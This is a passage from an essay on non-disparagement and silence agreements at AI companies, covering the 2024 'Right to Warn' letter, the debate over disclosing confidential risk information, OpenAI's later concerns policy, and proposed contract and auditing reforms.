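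The main objection to deals that pay employees for their silence is that the people at risk have no say in them. Suppose an employee has evidence of a danger in a new model. Publishing it would force the company to delay the model, at a cost of $20 million, and would prevent a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion accident. The expected benefit to the public is $100 million. But the company can offer her $2 million to stay silent, and if she accepts, both gain. The public has far more at stake than the company, but it can't make a competing offer because it doesn't know the evidence exists.

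Hoffman and Lampmann, in *Hushing Contracts*, raise the same objection to agreements that conceal sexual misconduct, even those both sides accepted freely. They criticise a 2018 New York law that allows secrecy if the victim still wants it after 21 days. The wait protects her from a hasty decision but does not protect the next victim. Similarly, giving departing OpenAI staff two months to decide and a free lawyer would have been much fairer to them but no safer for the public.

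Governments already limit what people can be paid to keep quiet about. Bot Mutiny reported that Britain's planned restrictions on NDAs would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they choose.

A defender of paid silence can reply that the researcher has no duty to speak. If she may keep quiet for free, it is hard to see why she may not do so for money. Ferzan (2023) identifies this problem in *NDAs*, pointing out that bans based on harm to other people may assume that the signer had a duty to rescue them.

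In *Selling Silence*, which is about sexual harassment, Scott Altman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that a victim has no duty to speak while doing so is painful and risky. The pain and risk may fade over the years until she does have a duty to warn others, but by then she has promised not to. He also argues that accepting money to keep a harasser's secret makes someone complicit in a way that simply staying quiet does not, though he thinks victims' limited choices partly excuse them.

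The argument about future duties applies well to AI. A researcher may leave with only a vague worry about a flaw in a weak model. If the company releases a far more powerful model with the same flaw two years later, her knowledge becomes important in a way she could not have foreseen when she set a price on her silence. She may also have helped to build the model, which arguably gives her more responsibility than a victim of harassment has. The argument about complicity is less convincing here, because harassment is always wrong, while managers who release a model may honestly and reasonably disagree with her about the risk.

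Promises of silence also have the most effect on people who take promises seriously. An article in Government Executive (2019) argued that the threat of a lawsuit deters people partly by implying that speaking would be wrong. Beth Barnes, who signed OpenAI's release and later worked at the independent evaluator METR, wrote that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She thought signing probably did have some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see that she kept her agreements and could be trusted with their secrets. An unfair clause may therefore be most likely to silence conscientious former staff, the people whose warnings the public would have most reason to believe.

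The defence based on free choice is also weaker when an employee first sees the terms when she is leaving. A job applicant can compare offers, but a departing employee can't take back the work she has already done. She may be rich enough to refuse, as Daniel Kokotajlo was, but that doesn't make it fair to make her lose money for refusing. Severance pay is easier to defend because she can turn it down and be no worse off.

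### When silence looks like approval

A hidden agreement to stay quiet can mislead people who never signed it, such as job applicants or legislators, who may take former employees' silence as a good sign. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. She thinks each former employee has a 20% chance of criticising a careless company and a 2% chance of criticising a careful one. If ten former employees all say nothing, she should lower her estimate that the company is careless from 50% to about 12%. But if all ten secretly promised to stay quiet and would keep that promise at either kind of company, their silence isn't evidence either way, and her estimate should stay at 50%.

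A duty to keep a non-disparagement clause secret can outlast the clause itself. OpenAI emailed Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017, to release him from his clause. He realised that he still couldn't mention the release, because he had also promised not to reveal that the clause existed. He asked for permission, and OpenAI gave it. Former colleagues who didn't think to ask may have kept their own releases secret.

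A company can reasonably keep the size of a severance payment private, since disclosing it could weaken the company's position in other negotiations. It is much harder to justify hiding that a former employee has promised not to criticise the company.

### Why are bans on criticism harder to defend?

The arguments for secrecy all concern particular information that could do harm if it got out. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever publishes them and whatever that person thinks of the company. A non-disparagement clause instead restricts remarks because they are unfavourable. Under such a clause, an employee may tell a conference that the safety tests were excellent but not that they were poor, although either remark reveals about as much. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that OpenAI's exit terms would have stopped former staff from criticising the company even when they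 used only public facts and revealed no secrets.

A non-disparagement clause makes honest praise less valuable, because nobody can tell whether the speaker would have been allowed to criticise the company. A company that really is careful therefore has something to gain from letting its staff criticise it.

Non-disparagement clauses are easiest to justify in a paid settlement of a personal dispute. Suppose a company dismisses a manager for bullying, and she plans to tell reporters that it fired her for raising safety concerns. The company can't answer her properly without exposing the colleagues who complained. It could sue her for defamation, but a trial would make their evidence public. If the company instead pays her to drop the dispute and she agrees not to disparage it, her colleagues keep their privacy. A mutual clause also stops the company from disparaging her and damaging her chances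 of finding another job.

A narrow agreement could achieve this by covering only the circumstances of her dismissal, letting her say that she signed it, and leaving her free to criticise the company's models. Even an agreement this narrow could hide something important if the company really did fire her for raising a safety concern, so it would also need an exception for warnings about risk.

Mutual promises make a deal fairer to the two sides but not to anyone else. Piper wrote that when OpenAI released former employees from their promises in 2024, it left some out, including Ilya Sutskever, whose promise was mutual. He had helped lead the company's work on controlling future AI systems, so the public had more reason to want his opinion than almost anyone else's.

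### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

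The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. They also complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not make or enforce an agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
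- It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with the right expertise.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
- It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

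Under the signatories' principle on sharing confidential information, employees should remain free to go straight to the public only until their company had an adequate anonymous process. After that, they should use the process first. In either case, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore protect its secrets by setting up a process that its staff trusted.

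The letter does not define an "adequate" process or specify when one has failed. Saunders gave the example of a company that promises to respond to concerns within 30 days. An employee reports a concern, hears nothing by the deadline, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. He thought the principles should not protect someone who instead ignores a working process and posts an angry message containing intellectual property.

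The letter covers only concerns about risk, not criticism of an employer in general. A company that accepted every principle in the letter could still ban complaints about pay or prices, and it might argue that Sofia Liguori's objection to military contracts was political rather than about risk.

### Would it let out too many secrets?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the letter was a serious mistake. He supported some protection for whistleblowers, but argued that disclosing AI companies' confidential information could be "outright dangerous". He thought the proposal gave safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal secrets whenever they personally thought it right. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected Achiam's posts and several replies in *OpenAI #8*.

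Achiam's phrase "at will" leaves out the condition that staff first use an adequate process, but he had a point about how broad the proposal was. Unlike the principle on open criticism, the principle on confidential information has no exception for trade secrets, and Saunders took it to cover all confidential information related to a concern. The condition would also have restrained nobody at first if no company had an adequate process in June 2024. The signatories could have answered much of this criticism by ruling out publishing model weights and dangerous technical methods in all cases.

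Achiam would have preferred a right to discuss risk without using confidential material. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, explained that this might not be enough, because AI companies make voluntary promises about safety and outsiders have no good way to check whether they keep them. A team that doesn't get enough time to finish its safety tests may need internal information to prove it. Hilton's example is convincing, though it supports disclosing how long a test lasted much more than disclosing how the model works.

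Achiam also worried about trust inside companies. He wrote that safety researchers had long been able to talk publicly about the dangers of AI, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If they claimed a right to disclose it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked her opinion on launches knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that people will accept objections made inside a company, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would invite someone who might later go to a newspaper.

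Mowshowitz thought the principle on confidential information went too far, because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate for a leak. He thought someone who sees an extreme danger should break the rules and accept the consequences, but that it was reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist the leaker. Accepting dismissal makes some sense, since a company can hardly keep sharing secrets with someone who publishes them. But if leakers also lose $2 million of earned pay, only people who are rich or unusually brave will warn the public.

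### What if the warning is wrong?

A mistaken warning can delay a useful product and make people less likely to believe the next warning. The risk of one grows with the number of people who can issue warnings. Suppose 200 employees know about a safe model, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is about 87%. Colleagues can correct each other, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a large company still can't let every worried employee publish its secrets.

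The signatories answered that experts should examine a concern in confidence before anyone makes it public. This is a good reason to set up an independent process, but it weakens the case for letting staff go straight to the public when a concern isn't urgent.

Other critics complained that the letter contained too little information. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Another signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer and had signed because every leading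 AI company should meet a higher standard.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wanted the signatories to speak out immediately. In *The Open Letter*, he called it baffling that they worried about "a piece of paper they signed" instead of describing the dangers, and suggested they could earn money by writing books. Kokotajlo had already risked most of his wealth for the freedom to speak, so the criticism was unfair to him. Hammond also missed the letter's purpose, which was to let people warn of dangers even if they can't afford such a sacrifice.

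### How did the companies respond?

OpenAI did not accept or reject the principles. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company also mentioned its anonymous hotline and the safety committee on its board. Google declined to comment to the New York Times.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) later met some of the signatories' requests. It lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company, and explicitly includes reports of catastrophic safety issues to California's attorney general. But OpenAI's own compliance team runs the anonymous internal hotline and decides whether a safety concern should go to the board's committee. The signatories had also asked for anonymity that staff could verify, whereas employees have to trust OpenAI's statement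 that it can't identify anonymous reporters from metadata.

OpenAI promises in its policy that people who report misconduct will normally get an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. Outside the European Union, the policy's definition of "personnel" doesn't mention former employees. The policy doesn't include an independent organisation of the kind the letter's signatories wanted, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI has therefore set up part of the process described in the letter, but has not accepted that staff may go public if that process fails.

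### What would fairer contracts look like?

The simplest reform is to let equity vest without conditions. The grant would state that the company can't cancel vested equity because of anything the employee says or refuses to sign. In the earlier example, this would remove the $240,000 expected cost of speaking, leaving about $12,500 if she were still bound by an ordinary non-disparagement clause.

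A rule that protects only the pay an employee has already earned would leave her unvested equity at risk. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million was due to vest. By his account, the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he refused. He says he lost his job largely because he had sent the board a memo about weak security, while OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had leaked information. Whichever account is right, a company can withhold a lot of money when a large block of equity vests on a single date. Monthly vesting from the first day would greatly reduce that amount.

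Guaranteed access to share sales would stop a private company from making a critic's equity worthless without cancelling it. The equity plan could let every holder sell the same proportion at the same price. Companies may object to giving competitors' staff the information that sellers receive. The software company Rippling gave this reason for barring such staff from a sale. Holding a separate sale for them on equal terms would largely solve that problem. The guarantee is most useful if the plan also requires regular sales, because otherwise the company could choose not to hold any.

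Time limits would free former employees from promises they made decades ago. Such limits suit trade secrets, which lose their value as technology advances, and personal disputes, which matter less over time. They work poorly for safety warnings, because if a researcher must wait two years before she can criticise a model, the company may have released and replaced it by then.

An exception to the non-disparagement clause for warnings about risk would let employees speak while their warnings are still useful, and would do little harm to an honest company. But people disagree about what counts as a risk, and if the company decides, employees may stay quiet to be safe. The contract should instead protect any concern an employee reasonably believes to be about risk, and leave disputes to someone independent. Dropping the clause altogether would be simpler. Google has moved in that direction for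 former DeepMind staff, which *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) calls a U-turn. Neither change would let an employee publish confidential evidence.

If companies published their standard contracts, applicants could read the exit terms before accepting a job, and outsiders would know when they can infer little from an employee's silence. Grassley would not have needed to ask OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements. But publishing harsh terms doesn't stop a company from using them, and outsiders still couldn't see special deals with senior people. Companies could also publish the number of people under non-standard speech restrictions, without naming them.

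Sending warnings to an independent organisation would be the best way to deal with leaks and false alarms. Saunders suggested that a report should go at the same time to every board member, any relevant regulator and a technical expert at a government body. The independent organisation would keep the evidence secret, but could tell the public that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. That would give an anonymous employee's warning some credibility. But the organisation might have no power to stop a release, and might be reluctant to criticise a company that funded it.

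Hoffman and Lampmann describe a related idea from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Under his proposal, a victim of sexual misconduct could sign an NDA only if a third party held her allegation and released it to investigators if someone else accused the same person. For AI, waiting for a second report would filter out some mistakes, but it could be disastrous if only one person had noticed the danger, so an expert should read each warning as soon as it arrives.

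Outside auditors can investigate without waiting for an employee to come forward. If they ask everyone on a team the same questions, nobody has to identify herself as a whistleblower. They could check the company's records to see how long a safety test lasted, so no researcher would have to risk her equity to reveal it. However, auditors may look only at what the company hired them to examine, while an employee might notice a problem nobody thought to include in the audit.

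Auditors can face some of the same pressures as staff. Sayidali and colleagues warn that AI companies can withdraw access from outside testers who find something inconvenient. An auditor who has signed a broad NDA and hopes to be hired again has reasons to stay quiet. Her contract should therefore guarantee access until the audit is finished and let her publish her conclusions without the company's consent, leaving out only trade secrets and dangerous technical details.
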